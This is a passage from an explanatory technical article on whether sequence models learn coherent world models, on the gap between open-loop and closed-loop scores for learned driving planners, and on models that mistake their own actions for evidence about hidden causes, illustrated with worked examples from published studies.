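To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that the models' routes implied. They had each model generate a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, then ran an algorithm that starts with the real intersections and no streets. As long as a route is legal, the algorithm adds the real streets on that route. At an illegal turn, it adds a false street in that direction, choosing the end point that lets as many of the following turns as possible fit the map. No street may be longer than half a mile in the main version, and no intersection may have more than four streets leading out.

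This procedure favours the true map wherever it can, but the random-walk model's map still contained streets that pointed in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over their neighbours. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

As a control, the researchers tested whether a good map with a few random errors could produce the same picture. They took valid routes and changed the direction of one random turn in about 20% of them, matching the share of invalid routes from the random-walk model. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

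The control rules out isolated errors as the explanation, but the model could still have a correct map. After the researchers change one label, the rest of the route still follows real streets from the correct position, so adding a short false street is usually enough to make the route fit. If the model generates turns for the wrong intersection, several turns in a row may not fit, and the algorithm has to add stranger streets. Either an incorrect internal map or a correct map with an incorrect estimate of the taxi's position could cause this.

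### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models could find a new route when a driver has to leave the planned one. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal turn that still left a path of fewer than 100 steps to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
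|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

For the shortest-path model, one detour was apparently enough to make most affected routes invalid. Its test routes average about 39 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes have none, which is almost exactly the share that stayed valid. The random turn sometimes matches the model's own choice, so the true share of undisturbed routes is somewhat higher, and even fewer of the valid routes can be recoveries from a detour.

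The difference comes from which routes the training data covers. A shortest path never contains a wrong turn followed by a correction, so a history with a detour lies outside the support of the shortest-path data, and a model trained on that data has no examples of what to do next. Random walks often contain wrong turns, so a forced detour looks much like any other step.

Model size and the amount of training data do not explain the result. The noisy shortest-path model has 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the random-walk model, and was trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. Its routes were more varied than exact shortest paths, but they all still headed efficiently towards their destinations, and the model was no better at handling detours.

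### Othello and seating puzzles

The same contrast appears in the board game Othello. Other researchers had already trained one transformer on championship games and another on synthetic games, and both did well on standard tests of legal moves. On compression, the championship model scored 0.00 and the synthetic model 0.98. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, and the synthetic model completed 97%. Next-token training can therefore come very close to recovering an automaton if the training sequences cover enough of it.

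The third domain was a logic puzzle for general-purpose language models. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some of the six possible arrangements. A state is the set of arrangements that remain. The researchers tested eight models released in 2023 and the first half of 2024, and let them reason step by step. When the statements left only one arrangement, accuracy ranged from 77% for Llama 2 to 100% for GPT-4.

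For the compression test, the models received two different lists of statements that left the same arrangements possible, and had to judge whether a further statement could be true. The 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 scored highest, at 0.53. GPT-4 scored 0.21 despite its perfect accuracy on the finished puzzles. No model had a distinction recall above 0.57.

For each pair of lists, the test compared the model's judgments of five further statements, and the pair failed if the judgments differed on any of them. A model that judged each statement wrongly 16% of the time, independently of the wording, would agree with itself on all five only 21% of the time. GPT-4's score is therefore consistent with a moderate error rate on incomplete puzzles, and does not have to mean that the model held two incompatible ideas of the seating.

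Models have improved greatly since 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated this test on current ones. A related benchmark, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), tests how well models track an automaton's state over long sequences. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models still struggled with long sequences from the harder classes of automaton. Pretrained models' scores also depended strongly on the format of the sequences, so testing with a single format can understate what a model can do.

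### Next-latent prediction

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so next-token training does not force it to maintain a compact summary of where the taxi is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add an objective that encourages such a summary. Let $h_t$ be the transformer's final internal vector at step $t$, from which it predicts the next token $x_{t+1}$. A small extra network $g$ has to predict the following vector without looking back:

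$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,\,x_{t+1})$$

Training minimises the usual log loss plus a penalty for the difference between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the actual $h_{t+1}$. A further term compares the token probabilities that the two vectors produce. Since $g$ receives only the current vector and the new token, $h_t$ must contain all the information about the past that $g$ requires. After training, developers can discard $g$ and run the transformer as usual.

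Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, $h_t$ contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future. They do not prove that it contains only that information, so two routes to the same corner could still produce different vectors. Experiments are needed to find out how much irrelevant information $h_t$ leaves out.

Teoh and colleagues trained on the same random walks as Vafa and colleagues. Their transformers had 48 layers, like the original random-walk model, but were much narrower, with 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They trained for six passes through the data instead of one because performance was still improving after the first. In the evaluation, they reduced the maximum distance between origins and destinations from 100 steps to 50, so that failures of long-range planning would not count as errors in the map.

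With the added objective, compression was 0.71, and 95% of routes stayed valid when random detours replaced 75% of turns, up from the original 0.50 and 74%. The added objective accounts for only part of this improvement, because a plain next-token model with the same new architecture and training reached 0.65 and 85%. Another method, which trains the model to predict several tokens ahead, also kept 95% of routes valid under detours, but its compression was only 0.64.

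In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later ran the original test code on the released models. They made the detours harder by replacing turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

| Model trained on random walks | Compression, shorter routes (Teoh and colleagues) | Compression, original test (Beckmann and colleagues) | Success with 75% adversarial detours (Beckmann and colleagues) |
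|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.5 billion parameters | not tested | 0.524 | 63.1% |
| Narrow model, next-token only | 0.65 | 0.523 | 77.5% |
| Narrow model, next-latent prediction | 0.71 | 0.556 | 78.5% |

On the original test, the plain narrow model compresses no better than the original model, so most of its apparent gain in compression seems to come from the shorter routes in the evaluation. The gain in handling detours is real, but next-latent prediction contributes one percentage point of it. Longer training is a likely cause of the rest, although the narrower architecture could also have helped.

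### A good map and a wrong position

Beckmann and colleagues also examined the internal activations of the original random-walk model and dispute that its map is incoherent. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. Given a position and a legal turn, linear probes found the correct next intersection in 89% of cases, even for starting points left out of the probes' training. When the researchers edited the encoded position, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of trials, which shows that it uses this information.

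They trace the illegal turns to errors in this position signal. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in the same internal space. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model can then favour a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This fits the reconstructed map, where the errors did not look like isolated mistakes.

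The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of steps in the training distribution. In routes between random pairs like those used for the map, they make up 5.4% of steps and account for 57% of the routes that end in an illegal turn. Repeated detours lead to the same kind of situation, which helps explain why the random-walk model begins to fail when three in four turns are forced. Its training data included detours, but few cases where the taxi had driven so long and was still so far from its destination.

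Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Neither measure reached its maximum, so either this correction is incomplete or the model has other faults.

Their analysis also shows that the compression metric, which is intended to test whether two histories lead to the same state, largely measures how well the model handles a long continuation. In all 146 pairs of routes that they inspected, they could correctly identify the shared intersection from the activations at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, compression fell from 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.167 for those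 more than 60 away. A high score can also mislead. Early in training, one model scored 0.404 on compression when fewer than 2% of its routes stayed on real streets, because it could make the same mistakes after both histories.

The shortest-path models' internal maps do seem to be poor, since the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the exact shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. For the random-walk model, the behavioural result still stands, because a passenger gets an illegal route whether the map or the position is wrong, but the remedy depends on which it is. A model with a good map may only need more training on long journeys, which Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding.

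### When the rules are unknown

All these tests require knowing the true automaton. Without it, an evaluator cannot choose two histories that lead to the same state, list the continuations that should distinguish two states, or check whether a turn is legal. Vafa and colleagues name this requirement as their main limitation, together with the restriction to rules that a finite automaton can express.

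The second restriction is easier to remove. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests only whether a model ever makes an illegal move, which requires a legality checker but no list of states. An opponent program plays legal chess moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. The test also avoids the probability threshold and doesn't penalise a model for ignoring legal but bad moves.

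They trained 24 chess models, and those trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. But the program forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a next-token model trained on ten million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in fewer than 40% of games, or 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves. Choosing the move to which the model gave the lowest probability, as in the adversarial taxi detours, worked about as well as playing at random. Detour tests may therefore miss weaknesses that a more directed search would find, and even a directed search cannot prove that a model has none.

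Vafa and other researchers later proposed a test that does not rely on whether sequences are legal. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) repeatedly fits a trained model to small artificial datasets and examines how it extrapolates from them. For example, a model trained on planetary orbits should extrapolate consistently with Newtonian mechanics if it has learned those laws. The evaluator still has to specify the laws in advance. This is easy for a street map or a board game, but scientists who train a sequence model on proteins or DNA may hope to discover the underlying rules.

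## Driving planners: scores on recorded data and scores when the model drives

The taxi models chose turns on a map without traffic. A self-driving car also has to deal with other road users, whose behaviour depends partly on what the car does. The car's planner chooses its path for the next few seconds, usually as a list of future positions called waypoints. Many recent planners are part of end-to-end models, which learn by behaviour cloning to turn camera images into waypoints.

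### Open loop and closed loop

In open-loop evaluation, the planner receives a recorded moment from a human drive and plans a path, but the car never follows it. The usual measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and the human's. If the human was 9, 17 and 24 metres down the road after one, two and three seconds, and the plan puts the car at 10, 20 and 30 metres, the error is 3.3 metres.

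In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives in a simulator. The car follows the start of the plan, the simulator computes the new situation, and the planner plans again. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark that supports both open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. Its open-loop score measures only closeness to the human path, while its closed-loop score covers collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

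The two scores can differ because the planner reaches different states when it drives than those in the recorded data. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured this for garage, one of the models it tested on turns at junctions. When garage started from the human driver's recorded positions, it planned a point outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames. The figure rose to 12% when it started from positions it had reached by its own driving.

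Displacement error also penalises valid alternatives. If the human driver moved one lane over, a plan that stays in its lane may be 3.5 metres off but safe. Its error is much larger than that of a plan that hits a parked car by passing half a metre too close.

Another problem with open-loop tests is that other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a driver whom the planner cuts off carries on as if nothing had happened. The log shows how people responded to the human driver, but we can't determine from it how they would respond to a different manoeuvre, because that would be the effect of an intervention.

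Finally, a controller has to convert the planner's waypoints into steering and braking, so a closed-loop driving score doesn't measure the planner alone. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, left a learned planner called VAD unchanged but added a layer that adjusts its plans and a more careful braking rule. The closed-loop driving score rose from 42.26 to 55.89.

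These problems grow with the length of the drive. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores drops sharply once the simulated drive is longer than a single plan.

### Planning without cameras

For years, researchers compared end-to-end planners by displacement error on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a small network could match the best of these planners using only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration, without cameras or information about other cars. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists the network's average error as 0.35 metres, compared with 0.66 metres for UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model. The network also had a lower collision rate than UniAD, 0.37%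 compared with 0.62%.

This is possible because cars mostly keep moving as they were. If a driver speeds up by 0.2 metres per second every second, then after three seconds the car is only 0.9 metres ahead of where it would have been at constant speed. A network that extrapolates the current motion therefore scores well on most recorded moments, but it can't respond to a red light. When the network drives, its earlier decisions also affect its input, as with the imitation learner that keeps braking because it has just braked.

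Closed-loop tests reveal this weakness only if the car has to react to something. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with versions that had no cameras. DrivoR's lead grew substantially when the models drove in the RealEngine simulator. But on nuScenes scenes in another simulator, HUGSIM, the camera-free MemoryDrivoR scored 32.2%, not far below DrivoR's 36.4%. *Driving on Memory* attributes this small gap to the limited interaction with traffic in those scenes.

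### Scoring a plan by rules

*NAVSIM*, a later benchmark, is a compromise between the two kinds of test. As *DriveDPO* (2025) describes, a planner proposes eight waypoints covering the next four seconds, in each of about 12,000 recorded situations. A simulator moves the car along this path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each situation is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

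NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a serious violation reduces it to zero. EP measures progress along the route, TTC whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and C comfort. An otherwise perfect plan scores 0.92 with 80% progress and 0.58 if the car stands still.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score predicts driving better than displacement error does. They compared both with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light.

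They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For NAVSIM's score and eight planners, it was 0.90. For displacement error and seven planners, they report −0.36. A low error is good, so a useful measure should give a value near −1, and with seven planners only a value beyond about −0.79 would be statistically significant. (The seven pairs of numbers they list actually give −0.14, which is even weaker evidence of a relationship.)

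The two correlations come from different groups of planners, with only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt in both. Of these three, Hydra-NeXt has the best driving score, followed by Hydra-MDP and then UniAD. NAVSIM's score ranks them in the same order, while displacement error ranks them in reverse.

### SafeDrive

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SafeDrive shows the clearest disagreement between the two kinds of score, ranking third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth when it drives. SafeDrive (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is designed to estimate the chance that a candidate path avoids a collision with each nearby road user at each future moment. On NAVSIM it collided in only 61 of 12,146 situations.

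| Planner | No collision (NC) | On the road (DAC) | Time to collision (TTC) | Progress (EP) | NAVSIM score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |

Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution. NAVSIM deducts only about 8% for a plan that makes 80% progress. CARLA's standard rules multiply the driving score by 0.7 for each slow-driving violation, so three violations reduce the score of a completed route to 34%. Delays can also build up over a drive, such as when a car misses a green light and then runs out of time. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, similarly notes that in recorded drives the log fixes the car's progress, so a planner can't trade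 progress for safety.

The mechanism is plausible in general but fits SafeDrive badly. Wang and colleagues say the driving scores in this comparison follow Bench2Drive's rules, which report slow driving separately and relax the time limit. Hydra-NeXt scores 73.86 under these rules and 65.89 when slow driving counts against it. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, both of which have higher driving scores. Since it leads them on every component in the table, no formula that rewards each component could rank SafeDrive below them.

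Caution could still have lowered SafeDrive's score if the car got stuck in traffic and failed to complete its routes. Part of its 7-point gap behind Hydra-NeXt may also be due to chance, because the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. A breakdown of SafeDrive's violations and unfinished routes would be more informative than the ranks.

With only eight planners, the correlation of 0.90 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from UniAD, Hydra-MDP and WoTE, which take the bottom three places in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five planners, the correlation is 0.6. NAVSIM's score may therefore be more useful for identifying weak planners than for choosing between strong ones.

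Wang and colleagues also assembled the data from published tables. They excluded planners known to have used different configurations on the two benchmarks, but the remaining planners still differ from one another in sensors, network size and training data. A planner with a larger image network may score well on both benchmarks for that reason alone. The correlation therefore doesn't show that raising one model's NAVSIM score will improve its driving.

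The proposed simpler proxy, NC × DAC × EP, also reaches 0.90. But several other formulas, including DAC × EP, do so on the same eight planners, so we can't tell from these data which formula would work best on new planners.

### Scaling up one model

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, got a more encouraging result by varying a single design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used teacher forcing to train autoregressive transformers of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving. The models predict the movements of several road users as tokens. The researchers fine-tuned them to follow a route, then let them drive for 30 simulated seconds, with a new plan every tenth of a second. As training compute increased, the open-loop loss and the number of failed drives fell along similar curves.

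*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found the same pattern when one type of model was trained on more data. The models collided and left the road less often, although the gains from behaviour cloning levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

In the Waymo study, Baniodeh and colleagues did not test whether the relationship holds between different architectures. Their result is sometimes taken to show that it does not, and Wang and colleagues describe it that way. Baniodeh and colleagues cite other studies that found a mismatch, and point out that the models in those studies differed in architecture, size and training objective. One of those studies, *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), combined several motion predictors with several planners and found that better open-loop accuracy did not always improve driving. In some cases, a predictor with up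 to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better.

Waymo's definition of failure is also a reason to expect the two kinds of score to agree in its test. A drive fails if the car causes a collision, gets much further than the human driver did, or gets much less far. The last two conditions reward imitation, as the training loss does.

### Closed-loop results from late 2026

The best planners now score close to the maximum on Bench2Drive. *MOVER* (2026) reports a driving score of 96.6 and success on 198 of the 220 routes. Results are very different in photorealistic simulators, which reconstruct scenes from real drives.

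Gao and colleagues tested whether leading models can make an ordinary turn at a junction, using 269 turns from the simulators AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. On NAVSIM's turns, the models' plans succeeded 86–95% of the time, even under a strict rule. When the same models drove, they completed 9–68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator.

| Driver | NAVSIM score (version 2) | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
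|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it. Small errors in direction were part of the cause. On turns that three models normally completed, the researchers rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. When they rotated it towards each model's weaker side, between a fifth and a third of these turns failed. They also corrected each plan on 71 failed turns by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°. This prevented 36 of the failures, while rotating the plans by the same amount in a random direction prevented only 3.

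A model can learn to make these corrections from its own mistakes. Gao and colleagues retrained a lane-keeping model on human drives, which raised its success rate on AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%. They then trained it in AlpaSim with DAgger, which adds corrected examples from the model's own driving, and the rate rose to 76%. Without those examples, the model did 9 to 15 percentage points worse on all three simulators. Training it to recover after the car was artificially pushed off course was less useful. The model learned to recover from such pushes but did not get better at unassisted turns.

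Learned planners also have trouble with sudden dangers. Gao and colleagues cite results from NavSafe-∞, a benchmark covering 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. Such comparisons can favor rule-based planners. Look notes that the rule-based planners that won on nuPlan received the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map, information that an end-to-end model has to infer from its sensors.

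Look removed this advantage. It built sixteen planners from textbook methods, such as searching a grid for a clear path and then optimising the car's speed along it. Each one replaced UniAD's learned planner but used the same imperfect perception and controller. In HUGSIM, nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's planner. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner did so in 31. It did no better than UniAD's planner when other cars steered towards it.

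In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, which shows that UniAD's planner is responsible for some of its crashes. This does not show that rule-based planners are better than learned ones in general, since the learned model WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

Look's results also allow a cleaner test of displacement error, because all sixteen planners use the same perception and controller. The rank correlation between low error on nuScenes and a high HUGSIM score is about 0.38, which is not statistically significant with sixteen planners. The planner with the lowest error ranked seventh in HUGSIM, and the planner with the highest HUGSIM score ranked sixth by error.

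### What simulators leave untested

Closed-loop scores do not necessarily carry over to another simulator either. Look also ran the sixteen planners on nuPlan, where they received exact positions and a map. Their main nuPlan scores correlate with their HUGSIM scores at only about 0.09. Part of the difference is deliberate, since nuPlan penalises cutting corners through the oncoming lane and HUGSIM includes cars that try to hit the planner. Even so, a claim that a planner drives well in closed loop is incomplete without the name of the simulator.

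Gao and colleagues found the same problem with learned models. Five of them had been developed or evaluated by their makers on one of the three simulators, and on average they completed 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two. The researchers' own model also completed half as many turns on Odyssey when they changed its controller.

Simulated road users are another weak point. In nuPlan's reactive mode, other cars keep a sensible distance from the vehicle ahead, but they follow the centre of their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. The simulation therefore cannot show whether a pedestrian would have stopped, hurried or stepped back as the planner's car edged towards a crossing.

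Simulated images can differ from real ones too. Zhao and colleagues found that planners perform much worse when the images come from a different source than in training, although adapting the model restored most of the lost performance. nuPlan's model of the car calculates its path from speed and steering angle without simulating tyre grip. The dataset also excludes heavy rain and night driving, so a high nuPlan score gives no direct evidence about braking on a wet road at night.

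## The prize-or-frog problem: when a model takes its own actions as evidence

Recorded drives cannot show how other road users would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. The same difference between observing an action and choosing it can make a model mispredict the results of its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with a game in which a model predicts an expert's runs perfectly but makes wrong predictions once it chooses the actions itself.

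### Conditioning and intervening

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. About half of the records therefore read "box 1, prize" and the rest "box 2, prize".

A model trained on these records gives each box a probability of 1/2 and, after either choice, predicts the prize with probability 1. No model could predict the expert's runs better. When the model itself plays, it doesn't know where the prize is. It samples a box, say box 1, and predicts the prize with probability 1 because every recorded run with box 1 ended with the prize. But it picked the box at random, so the correct probability is 1/2.

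Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the player opens. The model's prediction conditions on $a$:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1\times1+0\times0=1$$

The expert's choice reveals $\theta$, so the probability that the prize is in the opened box is 1. The model's own choice reveals nothing about $\theta$, which should keep its original probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. In causal inference, $do(a)$ denotes an action set from outside:

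$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

The prize's location is a hidden common cause, or confounder, because it determines both which box the expert opens and what is inside it. The do-operator removes the link from the location to the choice, since a player who doesn't know the location can't respond to it. Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a model mistakenly treats its own actions as evidence about hidden causes.

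The records alone are not enough to determine which calculation is right. If a host put the prize into whichever box the player opened, the records would look the same, and the correct answer would be 1 for any player. The right calculation therefore depends on whether the prize is placed before or after the player chooses a box. If the model can see where the prize is, the two calculations agree.

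More data or a larger model would not help, because the model's predictions about the expert are already exact. The horizon-free bound on behaviour cloning does not apply, because no policy can match this expert without seeing the location. The error appears only when something outside the model determines the outcomes. If the model generated them too, its games would look just like the recorded ones.

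*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes how this could happen in a language model. A user asks about a research paper, and the model, unsure who wrote it, guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name an author often know who it is, so the model then treats its own guess as reliable and continues as if Maxwell were the author.

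### Repeated choices

Over a longer run, a player can learn about the hidden cause from the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues use a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly pulls one of five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. With $o_i$ for the result of pull $i$, a model that conditions on everything in the history gives arm $\theta$ a probability of being the best proportional to

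$$P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(a_i\mid\theta)\,P(o_i\mid\theta,a_i)$$

Treating past actions as interventions means leaving out the factor $P(a_i\mid\theta)$, while the results still count as evidence.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. The missing payout should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best to a third, lowering its probability from 20% to about 8%. But an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so a model that treats its own pull as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the probability rises to 33%. After five unrewarded pulls of arm 3 in a row, it reaches 89%.

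In one of the simulated runs, the conditioning model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, received five payouts and never tried the best arm. When the model instead treated its past actions as interventions, it tried several arms and then mostly pulled the best one. This method is equivalent to Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. On each round, the model draws a guess about the hidden cause according to its current probabilities, then acts as the expert would if the guess were true. Under broad conditions, the model's behaviour converges to the expert's.

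Conditioning works in some settings. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. They found sharp boundaries between settings where the conditioning learner eventually matched the expert and settings where it repeated its first arm indefinitely. For the expert above, the boundary is at about 14% wrong feedback. Below that, evidence from the results eventually outweighs the false evidence from the learner's own pulls. In the example, 25% of the feedback is wrong, so a learner that has settled on a bad arm tends to stay there.

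The same researchers trained a simulated running robot to imitate an expert who knew the target speed. The learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a behaviour-cloning policy the last five steps made it perform worse on average, although those steps contained useful information about the target speed.

### Asking for a high return

Some systems choose actions to match a specified result. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict actions from the current situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To use it, one enters a high return and takes the action the model predicts. Ortega and colleagues point out that the return also depends on hidden causes, so conditioning on a high return makes favourable hidden circumstances look more likely than they are.

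Luck causes a similar problem. In a game from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, the recorded players choose equally often among three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Two-thirds of the runs that earned exactly 1 took the safe action and one-third took the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is

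$$\tfrac23\times1-\tfrac13\times2.5\approx-0.17$$

More data would not change this, because selecting runs by their return leaves out the lost gambles. Paster and colleagues prove that asking for an outcome works reliably only if the outcome carries no information about chance events beyond what the history and actions already give. Their method instead groups runs by the player's behaviour and conditions on each group's average return. This raised the best score in the gambling game from about 0 to the maximum of 1. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, it raised the best score from 0.80 to 0.99.

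A model's predictions of its own future actions can also be wrong. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, a diamond on the first turn leads to a win only a quarter of the time, because most of those players choose a heart on a later turn. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would follow a first diamond with two more.

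Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects this. Those games contain no failed diamond openings, so each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in finite problems with a single win-or-lose reward, provided the first policy gives every action some probability.

### A box that nobody opened

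Self-delusion can occur even when the data contain every possible sequence. Suppose the expert opens the wrong box by mistake in 10% of runs, so the records include prizes and frogs from both boxes. A model that treats its own choice as evidence predicts the prize with probability 0.9, but the correct probability is still 0.5. One could calculate the correct probability from the records if they also listed the prize's location.

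If there is also a third box that the expert never opens, each recorded run has the same probability whether that box always holds a frog or always holds a second prize. A model can therefore predict the recorded runs perfectly and still be wrong about the third box. The do-operator doesn't help, because its formula requires the probability of finding a prize in the third box, which the recorded runs don't determine. A neural network will still output a value for this probability, but that value depends on how the network generalises from the other boxes.

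| Added to the records | Is the error about boxes 1 and 2 corrected? | Are the contents of box 3 known? |
|---|---|---|
| More runs by the same expert | no | no |
| The prize's location in every run | yes | no |
| Runs that open box 1 or 2 at random | yes | no |
| Runs that open any of the three boxes at random | yes | yes |

Random choices solve the first problem because they do not depend on the prize's location, so conditioning on them gives the same answer as intervening. Estimates of the chance of a prize must use only the random runs, because mixing in the expert's runs would leave some of the error. The original game, with an expert who never errs, has both problems. Its records never show anyone opening the wrong box, and the calculation of 1/2 took the result of doing so from the rules of the game.

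Robot world models, which predict what will happen after a robot acts, can go wrong when their training data lack alternative actions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports that models trained on expert demonstrations do better on the demonstrated actions but have difficulty with others. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can fit data that contain only one action for each situation without learning what another action would do. On one set of simulated tasks, a model fine-tuned on the official data rated 80% of failing action sequences as successes.

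The researchers then altered successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which ones failed, and added all the results to the training data. Across four training runs, the share of failures rated as successes fell to between 30% and 43%. But in the main comparison, the share of successful sequences rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Adding the same number of failures from a robot's ordinary attempts helped much less. The average gap between the values predicted for successes and failures was then 0.014, compared with 0.124 with the altered demonstrations, which show different actions from the same starting point.

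### Estimating a new policy from old runs

Importance weighting uses old runs to estimate how well a new policy would do. It gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. Suppose an old policy opened box 1 in 80% of runs and box 2 in 20%, without knowing what was inside, and earned averages of 0.3 and 0.6 from them. A new policy would open each box half the time. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for box 1 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for box 2, and the estimate is

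$$0.8\times0.625\times0.3+0.2\times2.5\times0.6=0.45$$

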